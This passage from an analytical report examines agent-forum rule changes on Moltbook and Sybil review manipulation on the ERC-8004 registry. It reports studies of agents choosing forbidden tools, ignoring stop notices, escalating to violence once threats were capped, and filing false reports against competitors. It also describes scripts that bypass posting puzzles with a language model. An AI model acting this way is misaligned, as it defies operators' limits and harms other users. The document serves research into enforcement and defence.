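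The platform could count only an account's active days toward its probation, but a script could meet that requirement by posting one harmless comment a day. Li's four accounts had been slightly active before their flood, posting a combined 120 comments on 31 January, 101 on 2 February and 35 on 3 February. At least some were therefore several days old when the flood began, and a 24-hour probation would not have stopped those accounts.

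A limit on growth would have been more effective. If each account could post at most twice as many comments as on its busiest recent day, a group that started at 35 a day would need 12 days of doubling to pass 118,199. But honest agents also sometimes become busy overnight, for example when one of their posts becomes popular. The platform would also have to allow every account a minimum, perhaps 20 comments a day, so an operator with 1,000 accounts could post 20,000 comments on the first day.

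## What changed when Moltbook changed its rules

Moltbook published most of its limits in the files that agents read for instructions, and it changed those files six times in its first five weeks. Zerhoudi and colleagues treated the changes as natural experiments, comparing what happened before and after. They concluded that hard constraints work but soft guidance does not. Their figures are the most detailed record of how the forum responded, but most of the shifts they measured have other plausible causes.

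### Six changes and their measured effects

The Passau researchers found 41 old copies of the files in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The copies date from 30 January to 5 March 2026. Twenty-seven were of `skill.md`, which explains what an agent can do on the forum and includes sample commands. Twelve were of `heartbeat.md`, the checklist that agents download when they visit, and two were of `rules.md`, which lists restrictions. The researchers compared successive copies to date each change, then compared the forum's activity in the seven days before and after it. Their data end on 9 March, so they had only four days of activity after the last change.

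| Date (2026) | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | – | No visible effect |
| 5 February | A visit every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | First comment after 36 seconds (median); 90.1% of posts got a comment | 51 seconds; 32.0% |
| 8 February | First-day caps for new agents | 32.91 actions per agent on its first day | 3.96 (−88%) |
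| 14 February | No crypto promotion in m/general, the main community | 24,055 crypto posts a day there, 40.5% of its posts | 4,167 (−83%), 35.7% |
| 25 February | Puzzles before posting; looser rules on following | 12,176 posts a day, 8.3% flagged as spam | 31,629 (+160%), 15.6% |
| About 1 March | Rewritten checklist | 33,868 posts a day | 17,616 (−48%) |

None of the six changes has a full week on both sides without another change or disruption. For example, the week before the first-day caps includes the switch to more frequent visits, and the week after them includes the start of the crypto rule. A security breach and the forum's restart, which Li dates to 31 January and 3 February, disrupt the comparisons for the first two changes. The forum had been open for only four days when the first change appeared.

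Activity was also changing for reasons unrelated to the rules. De Marzo and colleagues measured a long decline, so comparing two successive weeks after mid-February would tend to show a fall even if Moltbook had changed nothing.

### The minting wave

Most posts on Moltbook in those weeks were not meant for anyone to read. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* classified 2.19 million posts up to 29 March and found that 62.8% were commands for handling digital tokens, nearly all of them minting commands. A typical post consisted of one line:

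`{"p":"mbc-20","op":"mint","tick":"CLAW","amt":"100"}`

This post claims 100 units of a token called CLAW under MBC-20, a protocol that outside developers had introduced and that used Moltbook's posts as a free public ledger. A separate website scanned Moltbook for such posts and credited the tokens to the accounts that made the posts. Operators could then link a cryptocurrency wallet and withdraw the tokens. Operators claiming tokens therefore had a financial reason to post as often as possible, whether or not anybody replied.

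Few accounts both minted tokens and posted ordinary text. Of the 172,738 accounts that posted, 63.7% published only token commands, 32.7% published only ordinary text, and 3.7% did both. The minting accounts probably belonged to a far smaller number of operators. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), which examined an early sample of 137,485 posts, found the same minting command 2,411 times under 136 agent names.

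The wave peaked on 9 February, the day after the first-day caps appeared. The forum received 371,221 posts that day, 96% of them token commands, and 73,750 accounts posted for the first time. The Passau data show a much smaller peak of 148,897 posts, on 11 or 12 February. They contain only 68,629 new agents for the week after 8 February, fewer than the other study found in one day. The Moltbook Observatory Archive's total for 9 February is close to 371,221, so the Passau crawler probably missed much of the wave.

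This wave alone could explain the apparent effect of more frequent visits. After 5 February, the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%, and Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that agents were now posting faster than they could comment. But over the two months, only 8.2% of token posts received a comment, compared with 61.3% of ordinary posts. Suppose ordinary posts continued to receive comments 90.1% of the time. If a share *x* of all posts were token commands, the overall rate would be

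0.901 × (1 − x) + 0.082 × x

which equals 32% when *x* is 71%. Token commands exceeded that share on the peak day, so ordinary posts may have received as many comments as before.

The 15-second increase in the typical wait for a first comment is even weaker evidence, because two datasets from the same forum differ by far more than that. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a median wait of 55 seconds over their whole dataset, whereas *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* reports 18.5 minutes.

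The new interval may also have spread slowly, because an agent that had copied the four-hour version into its own checklist would keep using it until something prompted an update.

### First-day caps and different newcomers

The first-day caps allowed three posts, 20 comments and one new community. First-day actions then fell by 88%, but posts hardly changed. Subtracting the average number of posts from the average number of actions leaves the other actions, mostly comments:

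before: 32.91 − 3.78 = 29.13

after: 3.96 − 3.57 = 0.39

Zerhoudi and colleagues take this as evidence that the cap curbed commenting, but the cap allowed 20 comments and the average newcomer wrote less than one.

A cap of 20 comments could reduce the average that far only if a few accounts had been writing almost all the comments. Suppose the same kinds of agents joined in both weeks and the cap only removed every comment after the 20th. The average could then drop to 0.39 only if no more than 2% of newcomers reached the cap, and under the old rules they would have had to write about 1,500 comments each on their first day. This is conceivable because bots flooded some Moltbook threads so heavily that 0.8% of posts held about half of all the comments De Marzo and colleagues stored. In that case, the 88% fall would reflect the behavior of fewer than 500 flooding accounts and be little evidence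 about the other 24,000 newcomers.

It is more likely that different kinds of accounts were joining. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* doesn't report how often minting accounts commented, but they earned nothing by commenting. If 95% of the newcomers after 8 February were minting accounts that never commented, the other 5% would have had to average about eight comments each to produce the overall average of 0.39. The number of communities per new agent also fell, from 1.42 to 1.04, as one would expect of accounts that post the same command in the same place.

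Comments across the whole forum also fell in the Passau data, from a peak of 2.2 million a day in early February to fewer than 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February. The caps cannot explain most of that drop, because first-day comments numbered only about 100,000 a day before the caps.

The "after" group averaged 3.57 posts, above the cap of three, which further suggests that some of its agents were not subject to an effective cap. The caps may have restrained some newcomers, honest or abusive, but the published averages cannot show how many.

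### The sentence about crypto

On 14 February a new sentence appeared in `skill.md`: "Do NOT post cryptocurrency promotion, NFT, or financial spam in m/general." Crypto posts in that community fell by 83% over the following week, but their share of its posts fell by only 4.8 percentage points. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that total volume was falling as well. Dividing the number of crypto posts by their share gives the totals:

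| Posts a day in m/general | Week before | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto | 24,055 | 4,167 | −83% |
| Everything else | about 35,300 | about 7,500 | −79% |
| All | about 59,400 | about 11,700 | −80% |

Posts on subjects that the new sentence didn't mention fell 79%, almost as much as crypto posts. If crypto posts had also fallen 79%, there would have been about 5,100 a day. The actual figure was about 18% lower, and that difference is the most one could reasonably attribute to the new sentence. Even that may be too much, because the minting wave was already subsiding.

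The calculation assumes that each percentage is a share of the whole week's posts, pooled. That may not hold, because the study elsewhere classes 64.1% of all posts in m/general as minting commands, which is more than the crypto share in any of the weeks it compares. The study may have averaged daily percentages or used two definitions of crypto. Either way, a rule aimed at crypto should have changed the mix of posts much more than it did.

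The share later fell to 15.1% in the week before 25 February, then rose to 53.1% in the week after, although the researchers report no change to the sentence. Minting operators may have stopped and resumed for other reasons, such as a token's price.

Zerhoudi and colleagues call this rule a content filter and count it among the hard constraints, but the archived file contains only a written request. A server filter for standard minting commands would have been easy to build, because a short program can recognise their shared format. Thousands of these posts a day continued to appear in m/general, which could not have happened if Moltbook had run such a filter there.

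### Puzzles before posting

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* describes how the server enforced the puzzles for the study's 13 agents that spring. After an agent submitted a post or comment, the server could return a short arithmetic problem, written in words and broken up with stray symbols. An invented example is "A cr[ab has twe-lve sh^ells and fi/nds thr]ee more". The agent had five minutes to send back the answer with two decimal places, here 15.00. Until it did, the post or comment stayed pending and hidden from other agents. Ten failures led to a suspension.

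An ordinary CAPTCHA admits people and keeps out programs. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) describes the reverse, a task that an AI agent can finish within a time limit but a human can't. Moltbook's test allows five minutes, which gives a person plenty of time to work out 12 plus 3. A spammer's script can also pass the problem to a language model and return the answer. *When Agents Talk* reports that people could bypass the test by either method.

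The puzzle adds a cost to each post. If solving one takes 300 tokens at the illustrative price of $1 per million, a burst of 5,000 spam posts costs an extra $1.50. That wouldn't deter anyone who expected to earn more than a few cents per hundred posts, but it would stop a script with no access to a model.

In the week after the puzzles appeared in `skill.md`, the number of posts rose by 160% and the share flagged as spam nearly doubled. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the puzzles failed to reduce spam. Their own data on the status of posts suggest a different reading. Multiplying the daily totals by the share with each status gives these approximate numbers:

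| Posts a day | Week before | Week after |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 7,300 | 8,700 |
| Pending | 3,500 | 21,100 |
| Failed | 1,300 | 1,800 |

Pending posts made up about nine-tenths of the increase, while verified posts rose by only 19%. The study doesn't report how much of the spam was pending. If most of it was, the puzzles may have reduced the amount of spam readers saw, even as the total grew.

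Hiding a post may not stop its operator from minting tokens, though. The Passau crawler could retrieve pending posts through Moltbook's public interface, so the website that credited tokens might have been able to as well. Operators would then have had no reason to solve the puzzles, which would explain why so many posts stayed pending. Nobody has checked whether the website credited pending posts.

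The 25 February date is also doubtful. Posts from the week before already had verified and failed statuses, so the server was probably setting puzzles before the file mentioned them, unless Moltbook labelled the older posts afterwards. Both weeks in the comparison may therefore have had puzzles.

On the same day, Moltbook relaxed its advice to be "VERY selective" about following other agents. The researchers suggest that this gave marginal content a wider audience. That could increase the number of comments, but it is less clear why it would more than double the number of posts. Another round of minting would explain the increases in posts, spam and crypto together.

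### The rewritten checklist

Around 1 March, Moltbook replaced its eight-step checklist with a four-step one. The new version told agents to reply first to activity on their own posts and to upvote anything they enjoyed. It also included the sentence "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the 48% fall in daily posts directly to that sentence.

The Wayback Machine first captured the new checklist on 5 March, and the researchers split their data at that date. If the change took effect on 1 March, more than half of the "before" week already fell under the new version. That week also overlaps almost completely with the week after the puzzles appeared in the file, when posting had surged. Posts later averaged 17,616 a day, still 45% more than the 12,176 a day in the week before the surge. The fall may therefore have been the end of a spam wave, and four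 days of data are too few to tell this apart from an effect of the checklist.

The instruction to reply first is a better test because it added a specific action that the earlier checklist lacked. The original author took part in 13.1% of threads before the change and 12.7% after it. The researchers suggest that the effect needed more time, but an agent following the default schedule would have gone through the checklist about 190 times in four days. Many thread authors may have been scripts that never downloaded the file, or agents that had already stopped running.

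Voting did not clearly respond either. After the checklist made upvoting an explicit step, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. The Passau paper attributes the rise to the checklist and concludes that agents had not upvoted before the change. However, well over half of posts in the preceding week already had an upvote.

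### Sorting rules by where they take effect

The division into hard constraints and soft guidance doesn't fit these results well. The 31 January comment limit was a hard constraint on paper, but it had no visible effect, and the server evidently did not enforce it on the most prolific accounts a few days later. Two of the claimed successes, the falls in crypto posts and in total posts, followed firmly worded sentences that agents were free to ignore and the server did not have to enforce.

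Grouping the rules by where they take effect is more useful than grouping them by how strictly they are worded. The three groups are limits that the server enforces, steps in a checklist that the agent carries out, and advice in a reference text.

| | Server limit | Checklist step | Reference advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it takes effect | On the platform's computers | In the agent, at each visit | In the agent, if it has read the text and still takes it into account |
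| Whose behaviour it can change | Any account's, including a script's | That of agents that download the checklist | That of agents that read the reference file |
| What happens if the agent ignores it | The server refuses or hides the action | Nothing | Nothing |
| Example from Moltbook | Puzzles before posting | Reply first to activity on your own posts | No crypto promotion in m/general |

Under this division, the comment limit and first-day caps count as server limits only if the server rejects the 101st comment or the fourth post. The published text doesn't establish whether it does, but anyone with a test account could have checked in a day.

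There is a strong case for separating server limits from the other two. Minting scripts did not need to read any of Moltbook's files, so no wording in them could have affected the scripts. Controlled experiments with language models also support the separation. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, gave three models a written list of the tools they were allowed to use. On 200 tasks designed to elicit violations, they still chose a forbidden tool 4% to 37% of the time, depending on the model. When a server removed the forbidden tools from those offered to the models, the rate was zero because the models could no longer choose them.

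*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested enforcement in a simulated town of ten agents that could rob, threaten or punch each other. The researchers designed the enforcement system themselves, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run. No crimes occurred in any run where the system refused criminal actions. When the system only recorded every action in a signed log, crime stayed at about its previous level. In one run that allowed a limited number of threats, the agents reached the limit and then started punching. A server limit on one kind of post could have a similar effect, for instance by moving minting commands from posts into comments.

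The case for separating checklist steps from advice is weaker, because both depend on the agent's cooperation. But a checklist shows the agent the rule just before it acts, and placement can matter a great deal. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) told agents to stop while they were checking the health of a server. Agents running on two OpenAI models never mentioned the notice when it came at the end of a command's output (0 of 20) and always did when it came as a message in the conversation (20 of 20), but none of them stopped. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials with the same setup, so compliance also depended on the model. A request to slow down produced no measurable change, while an automatic cut-off in the software that ran the agents stopped all 120 it was tried on. These models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may comply more often.

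Moltbook offers some indirect evidence that agents copy the examples they are given. Every sample command for posting in the 41 archived files used m/general as the destination. Even excluding its minting posts, m/general held at least 38% of the remaining posts, although agents could choose from more than 5,000 other communities. Agents thus seem to treat a default value in a ready-made command more like a checklist step than like advice, even though it appeared in a reference file.

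The operator's files can have a much larger effect than the platform's. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, an agent told to speak rarely averaged nine words per post or comment, one told to explain things averaged 261, and the control agent averaged 92. All three used the same model and the same checklist. Written guidance can therefore affect how agents behave, and they may follow it closely when their operator wrote it and it doesn't conflict with their other instructions.

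Written guidelines also cover matters that a server can't easily check. A server can refuse a fourth post or recognise a minting command, but it has no simple test for a misleading claim. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls guidelines on such matters a "Pretty Please" request, which may help but comes with no guarantee. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) gave simulated marketing agents rules against deceptive posts. Agents whose models had been trained on bad medical advice or insecure code broke the rules far more often than agents trained on good examples, though both had the same rules. When the researchers let agents report violations and removed anyone who was reported, the badly trained agents filed false reports against competitors, and honest agents were removed almost as quickly as the others. Enforcing a rule that depends on judgement can therefore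 create a new kind of abuse, which counting posts avoids.

### What a controlled trial would need

A trial could test the same rule in each of the three places by randomly assigning new agents to four groups. The first group would have no limit on first-day comments. The second would see a limit of 20 in the reference file, and the third would see it in the checklist. In the fourth, the server would refuse any first-day comment after an agent's 20th. All four groups would run at the same time, so a minting wave or a general decline would affect them equally.

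Moltbook would have to run this trial, because only the platform can apply different server limits to different accounts. It would also have to give each group the right files, for instance by asking agents to send their API key when they download the checklist. It should put all the agents it can link to one operator in the same group, since an operator who noticed a limit on one agent could switch to another.

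The platform's logs would record which agents downloaded the files and which requests the server refused. The main result should compare all accounts assigned to each group, including those that never read anything, because a real rule would apply to the same mix of accounts. Reporting minting accounts separately, and giving medians as well as averages, would keep a few hundred prolific bots from determining the outcome. Agents in different groups would still meet in the same threads, so a flood of posts from one group could change how the others behaved.

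The number of agents required depends on the size of the effect. A common rule of thumb for comparing two percentages is

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where *n* is the number of agents in each group, *p* is the average of the two percentages and *d* is the difference between them. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose 10% of newcomers with no limit write more than 20 comments, and advice lowers this to 8%. Then *p* is 0.09, *d* is 0.02, and each group needs about 3,300 agents. Moltbook could have filled all four groups in less than two days in the week after 8 February. At 30 new agents a day, roughly the rate in October, it would take more than 14 months. A trial on existing agents would be quicker, but it couldn't test a rule for newcomers.

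Outside researchers could test the two kinds of written rule with their own agents. The experiment with 13 agents on Moltbook is a useful example to follow because it changed one setting at a time, ran the agents in the same week and included a control. But it had only one agent per setting, so it can't separate the effect of a setting from chance. Chance differences can be large. In the simulated town, three runs with identical rules and no enforcement ranged from 0 to 33 crimes, and five runs under one system of punishment ranged from 2 to 123.

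Running 100 agents on each of two versions of the checklist for a week, with a visit every 30 minutes, would cost about $670 at the earlier figure of one cent per visit. The researchers would also need enough X accounts to claim 200 agents.

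## Whether reputation can sort good agents from bad

A server can limit how often an agent posts, but it is customers, not the server, who find out whether a booking agent keeps its appointments. One approach to open registration is therefore to admit every agent and have others use records of past conduct to decide which ones to trust, much as buyers on eBay choose among sellers they have never met. If 200 customers had rated the garage's booking agent and most were satisfied, the developer's agent could book there without asking her first.

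Reputation can sort good agents from bad only if enough customers report what happened and most of the reports are honest. ERC-8004 and Moltbook both keep public scores, but neither meets both requirements.

### How ERC-8004 builds a record

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, the first draft of the standard, proposed separate registries for identities, feedback and independent checks. Under the deployed version, the garage's record would build up as follows:

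1. The garage registers its agent and links the token it receives to a registration file. The file gives the agent's name, a description and the addresses where others can reach it, such as the address of its agent card.
2. After a job, a client adds feedback to the ledger. This consists of a number, up to two tags that describe what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with details such as proof of payment.
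3. Another agent asks the registry for a summary and supplies a list of reviewers it wants to include. The registry returns the plain average of their numbers.
4. The garage can also ask a validator to check a piece of work, for example by running the job again. The validator answers with a number from 0 to 100.

Xiong and colleagues found no working validation registry, up to 13 May 2026, on the chains they studied, so the fourth step was still a plan there. In the drafts, the agent also chooses its own validator, so a client would have to judge whether the two were independent.

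The rules for reviewers became looser over time. In the first draft, an agent authorised a client to review it when it accepted the client's task. A later draft from Ethereum required the agent's signature for every review and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed version has neither restriction, so any wallet can rate any agent it doesn't own or operate, using any number up to 10³⁸ in size.

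The signature was a weak defence against fake positive reviews, because owners could sign for their own fake customers. According to the later draft, fake identities could still inflate a reputation. But the signature would have stopped strangers from attacking an agent with bad reviews, and the deployed version allows both kinds of abuse.

The feedback is attached to the token, which the owner can sell. A buyer could therefore acquire a good record and run a completely different service under it.

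### Identities with nothing to rate

Xiong and colleagues' study, published in June 2026 and revised in October, covers 173,473 agents, few of which offered anything a client could use. Only about 12,000 had both a valid registration file and a declared service (3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base). The abstract describes these services as live, but the analysis counts what the files declare. If these services fail as often as the MCP servers that Afsar tried to start, the working share is much lower.

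A valid file can also contain very little information. One template, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", described 49,187 agents. Almost all of them were on BNB Smart Chain, where they made up roughly half of all registrations.

Ownership is concentrated. The 50 addresses that received the most tokens on each chain together received 48,260, or 28% of the total. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David counted registrations on Ethereum alone up to 9 June and found that owners with more than 250 agents held 40% of them, while owners with a single agent held 21%.

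Some of this concentration has an ordinary explanation. An address associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 tokens on Base and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses. The project Olas kept 605 tokens, each linked to a different service, in one contract (a program that runs on the blockchain). The number of tokens at one address is therefore a poor measure of how many agents one party runs.

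OB-David classed 98% of batch-registered agents on Ethereum as inactive, but also 94% of the others, so bulk registration doesn't explain most of the inactivity. About 95% of all agents there had never received a review.

### What a trustworthy score requires

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for relying on an average score. The first is that every number in it measures the same thing on the same scale. ERC-8004 lets developers choose the tags and scales, and they have used the number for ratings, response times and revenue in dollars. Even a single tag can mix scales. Half of the 19 records tagged `review` on Ethereum were 4 or lower, while a quarter were 86 or higher, which suggests that some reviewers rated out of 5 and others out of 100. An agent rated 4 out of 5 and 86 out of 100 would average 45.

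The second condition is that a few hostile reviews can't move the score wherever their author wants. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating can bring the average to any target *t* if its value is

v = (n + 1) × t − n × m

The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9. A single rating of

1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9 ≈ −155,000

would reduce its average to zero, and the contract would accept it. If the contract limited ratings to between 0 and 100, the worst possible rating would lower the average only to 99.8.

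Software that reads the ledger can apply such a limit itself. The blockchain services company Quicknode (2026) runs an ERC-8004 explorer that calculates scores only from values that are tagged as ratings and fall between 0 and 100. This would exclude the −155,000 value, but a few hundred zeros would still affect the score.

The third condition is that each review reflects a real interaction. On every chain, at least 95% of the records had neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Some reviewers might have been real customers who left out this evidence, so the researchers also searched Base for the type of transfer used by x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for web services in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the dollar). Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent one, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The ledger contains no evidence to support the other reviews, though they could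 still be genuine, since a client may have used a free service or paid in another way.

The fourth condition is that manipulation costs more than it can earn. One feedback record had a median cost of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. These are costs per record, because the researchers divided each transaction's fee by the number of reviews in it. At those prices, 1,000 false reviews cost

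- 1,000 × $0.055 = $55 on Ethereum
- 1,000 × $0.0042 = $4.20 on BNB Smart Chain
- 1,000 × $0.0027 = $2.70 on Base.

An attacker could write all 155,300 reviews on the three chains again for only about $620 in review fees. To use a different wallet for each review, the attacker would also have to send a little currency to each wallet.

On Base, the typical agent with traceable income had received $0.70, or 259 times the price of one review. Xiong and colleagues treat this as the value that the score protects. But the payments show only that the agent had customers, who may never have looked at its score. If buyers ignore scores, even cheap manipulation of a score earns nothing.

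### Reviewers with a common funder

To check for fake reviews, the researchers traced where reviewers' wallets got their first money. A new wallet on these chains needs the chain's own currency to pay fees, and someone has to send it. If wallet A first funded wallet B, and B first funded C, the researchers grouped B and C under A. They treated reviewers with a shared origin as a possible Sybil campaign.

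| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The last row shows what happens when the flagged reviewers' feedback is removed. (Another table in the paper gives 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%.) About 6,000 of the 34,461 rated agents would still have at least one review. Ethereum is least affected because its flagged reviewers wrote only about 40% of the feedback, compared with more than 90% on the other two chains.

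Wallets with the same funder may have different operators. Two strangers who buy currency from the same exchange may both receive it from the exchange's wallet, and a company may give each new customer a small starting amount. The study excludes contracts as funders, which removes some of these cases, but it gives no false-positive rate. The test can also miss an attacker who funds each wallet from a different source.

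On Base, the test flagged 92.6% of the reviews with payment proofs, the same share as for reviews with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proofs mean little because anyone can enter arbitrary data. But 669 of these reviews cited a payment number that matched a real payment, and all but one of those payments went through a single marketplace's escrow account. The reviewers may have copied the numbers from other people's payments or paid agents that they owned. Or they may have been real customers whose wallets the marketplace had funded, in which case the test was wrong about them.

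Other evidence of mass-produced reviews doesn't depend on the main test. On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents (41%) had no link to a registration file, so a client looking them up would have found no service to use. In another case, 80 wallets each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them then did nothing further. One operator had funded all 80 through a contract, a link the main test would have missed.

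Individual feedback records can seem just as uninformative. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a score of 100 for an agent on Ethereum, with the comment "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments." The comment is about the standard and doesn't mention the agent. Quicknode lists the same score and comment, dated a day earlier, for a different agent on Base.

Many of the suspicious reviews weren't flattering. On BNB Smart Chain, a single funder funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 reviews, 74% of the chain's total, and nearly three-quarters of those reviews gave a score of 70. Removing the flagged reviews raised the typical score of agents on that chain that also had other feedback. This looks more like automated activity, perhaps to make a service seem busy or to test a rating tool, than an effort to promote particular agents. On Ethereum, by contrast,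 removing the flagged reviews lowered the typical score of agents with a declared service by 15.9 points, as one would expect if people were inflating scores to attract clients.

The scores don't seem to measure quality. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with reviews on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and their scores on the two chains were almost uncorrelated (0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to compare but also means that clients can't use those scores to choose between them.

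### Proposed repairs and the response

Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test for whether an agent is live, so that directories can hide empty registrations. They would fix a unit and range for each tag and have the contract reject values outside the range. They would also replace the plain average with a median or trimmed average and limit each reviewer's weight, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Each review would have to refer to a payment or task that the system could verify. Reviewers might also put down a deposit, which they would lose if their review was successfully disputed.

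The median would stop the single rating of −155,000, but it offers little protection against many cheap ratings. To control the median of *n* honest ratings, an attacker needs *n* + 1 false ones. The average rated agent on Ethereum has two ratings, so three false ones would be enough, at a cost of 16.5 cents. Even against 1,552 honest ratings, the attack would cost only $4.19 at Base's price. A limit per reviewer would force the attacker to use more wallets, which are free to create. Both repairs would therefore help only if faking a reviewer or a review also cost more.

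The researchers reported their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard before publication. According to the paper, the team replied and the researchers revised the text in response, but the paper doesn't quote the reply or list the changes. The October version acknowledges that the open format is deliberate and that the specification warns against unfiltered averages. The standard's authors expected other companies to build reputation systems for reviewers on top of the public records. Xiong and colleagues found that none had emerged by May.

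There is a good case for publishing raw records and letting others do the scoring. The researchers could trace the reviewers' funding only because the ledger was public, and outsiders could not do the same with a company's private review database. But a developer who connects her agent to the registry today gets the records without the filtering needed to make them useful.

### Votes that agents never cast

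Moltbook's scores failed mainly because agents rarely voted. As on Reddit, members can vote posts and comments up or down, and authors earn points called karma. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of the 6.7 million comments they collected had no upvotes, and at most 1,084, or about one in 6,200, had a downvote. Among posts, 46% had at least one upvote, but downvotes made up only 0.6% of all votes, compared with a usual 10–20% on Reddit, according to the study.

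The researchers attribute this to the checklist that agents followed, which included commenting but did not include voting until March. An agent could read a bad comment and reply to it without rating it. As a result, useful comments and spam usually both had a score of zero, and a reader who sorted a thread by votes would have learned nothing about most of the comments.

The votes that agents did cast had little to do with content. Post length had a correlation of only 0.06 with upvotes. Length is weak evidence of quality, since a short post can be good, but other features, such as links, predicted upvotes no better.

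Karma was even less informative. The median agent had one point, while the leading agent had about 235,000 despite publishing only four posts. The most popular post in the dataset received 7,858 upvotes, so four posts could have earned at most about 31,000. To earn the rest from comments, the agent would have needed nearly a quarter of all comment upvotes on the forum. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the platform or someone else assigned the points from outside, though they don't show how. The crawler may also have recorded some posts before all their votes came in.

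Forged and missing signals need different remedies. On ERC-8004, a platform could discard suspicious reviews or make them more expensive. Moltbook had almost no votes, so it first needed to get agents to vote. Zerhoudi and colleagues credit the new checklist step with a small rise in comment upvotes.

Forged reviews and a shortage of honest ones also make each other worse. When honest reviews are scarce, a single forged one can determine an agent's score, as it often could on Ethereum. Stricter rules against forgery can make honest reviews even scarcer. OB-David worries that requiring proof of real dealings would drive away genuine participants. If Base had accepted feedback only from reviewers with a payment history, about 6,300 of its 122,798 records would have remained.

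### Basing a score on real dealings

Payment is the most obvious evidence that a client used a service. A registry could accept a review only if the reviewer's wallet had first paid the agent's wallet. This would exclude people who were never customers, but an owner can pay their own agent from a second wallet and lose only the transfer fee. If a transfer on Base costs about as much as a review, 1,000 "paid" reviews would cost $5.40. If a marketplace took a 10% commission on $1 payments, those reviews would cost $100, but honest sellers would pay the commission too.

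Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, propose to ignore reviews and work from payments alone. Their method gives each buyer a personal score for every unfamiliar service, based on what the customers of services the buyer already uses have paid for. Suppose the developer's agent has paid a weather service $3. Another customer has paid the same weather service $2 and a route planner $5. The link from her agent to the route planner is only as strong as its smallest payment:

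min($3, $2, $5) = $2

An attacker who owns a bad route planner can invent a customer and have it pay the planner $1,000, which costs almost nothing because the money returns to the attacker. But the customer must also spend $2 at the weather service to create a $2 link to the developer's agent, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. In the strictest version of the method, the links can't total more than the $3 that the developer's agent spent.

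The researchers tested the method on 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million in total, from March to August 2026. The best-performing version, which relaxes the strict cap, correctly predicted the next new service for 23.6% of buyers with its first suggestion, compared with 3.7% for ranking services by number of customers. In simulated attacks, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for an ordinary recommendation method that counts shared customers.

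The average buyer in the data had spent about $37, so an attack costing 20 per cent of that would take only around $7.50 per buyer, though the 813 buyers in the test may have spent more. The method can't help a buyer with no payment history, and it assumes that the attacker owns none of the services the buyer already uses. More fundamentally, it predicts what buyers will pay for next, and people sometimes pay for bad services. Ramji and colleagues did this work at Circle, which issues the stablecoin used for most of these payments and would benefit if payment records became the basis of trust.

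Deposits give the seller something to lose, but someone has to decide when the seller forfeits it. A contributor to the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, argued that a deposit without a way to settle disputes gives too little security for most uses. The contributor also opposed building one type of deposit into the standard, because agents do such different work. Another post in the thread suggested holding the buyer's payment in escrow until an agreed check succeeds. For example, a third party that both sides trust could rerun the job.

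Such checks take time and money. *ERC-8004* reports that one team that tested a validator for the standard allowed 24 hours for challenges. That wait might suit a large computing job but not an agent that needs an answer in seconds. Ramji and colleagues cite a minimum charge of $1 for one kind of independent evaluation, which is 100 times the median x402 payment.

A platform could also require reviewers to be distinct people, so that 1,000 false reviews would take 1,000 participants. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes cryptographic credentials that let reviewers hide their addresses but prevent anyone from using the same credential twice. The issuer must still make sure that each person gets only one. The credential doesn't show that its holder used the service, and people can sell their reviews.

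*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much a buyer can lose to a dishonest seller instead of trying to calculate a reliable score. Each agent gives a fixed allowance of trust to agents it knows. If the developer's agent allows a friend's agent $20, and the friend's agent allows the garage $5, the developer's agent can pay the garage up to $5 through that connection. The system reserves the $5 until the buyer reports how the job went. A bad report uses up the allowance permanently, and a good or neutral one restores it. The garage could create 10,000 fake customers without increasing the limit, because none of them would have an allowance from the friend's agent.

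Authorising a typical payment this way costs between 4 and 21 cents on Ethereum, which is reasonable for a car inspection but far too much for a one-cent data request. Newcomers have no allowance from anyone, so a new seller must pay one of a set of trusted agents for its first connection. Everyone else has to trust whoever chooses those agents.

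## What an admitted agent can do to the others

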